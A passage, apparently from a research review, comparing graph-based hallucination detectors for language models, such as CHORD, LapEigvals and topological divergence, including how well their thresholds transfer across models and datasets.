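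CHORD also builds a graph, but from activations instead of attention. Its nodes are pieces of a token's activation vector at different layers, and CHORD learns the weights of the links between them. Deng and colleagues cite LapEigvals as evidence that relations between tokens help detect hallucinations, although its eigenvalues contain only one number per token. Their own results are better evidence, because a simple graph of distances between tokens' activations, with no learned links, scored 0.62–0.67 on unseen models, compared with 0.47–0.52 for the raw activations.

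Their main comparison includes neither topological divergence nor symmetrised Laplacians. Noël tested whether thresholds carry over from one model to another, and accuracy dropped to about 50%. The direction of the effect stayed the same, and about 50 labelled examples were enough to set a new threshold. Bazarova and colleagues tested transfer between datasets but not between models, so it is unknown whether topological divergence would transfer better between models.
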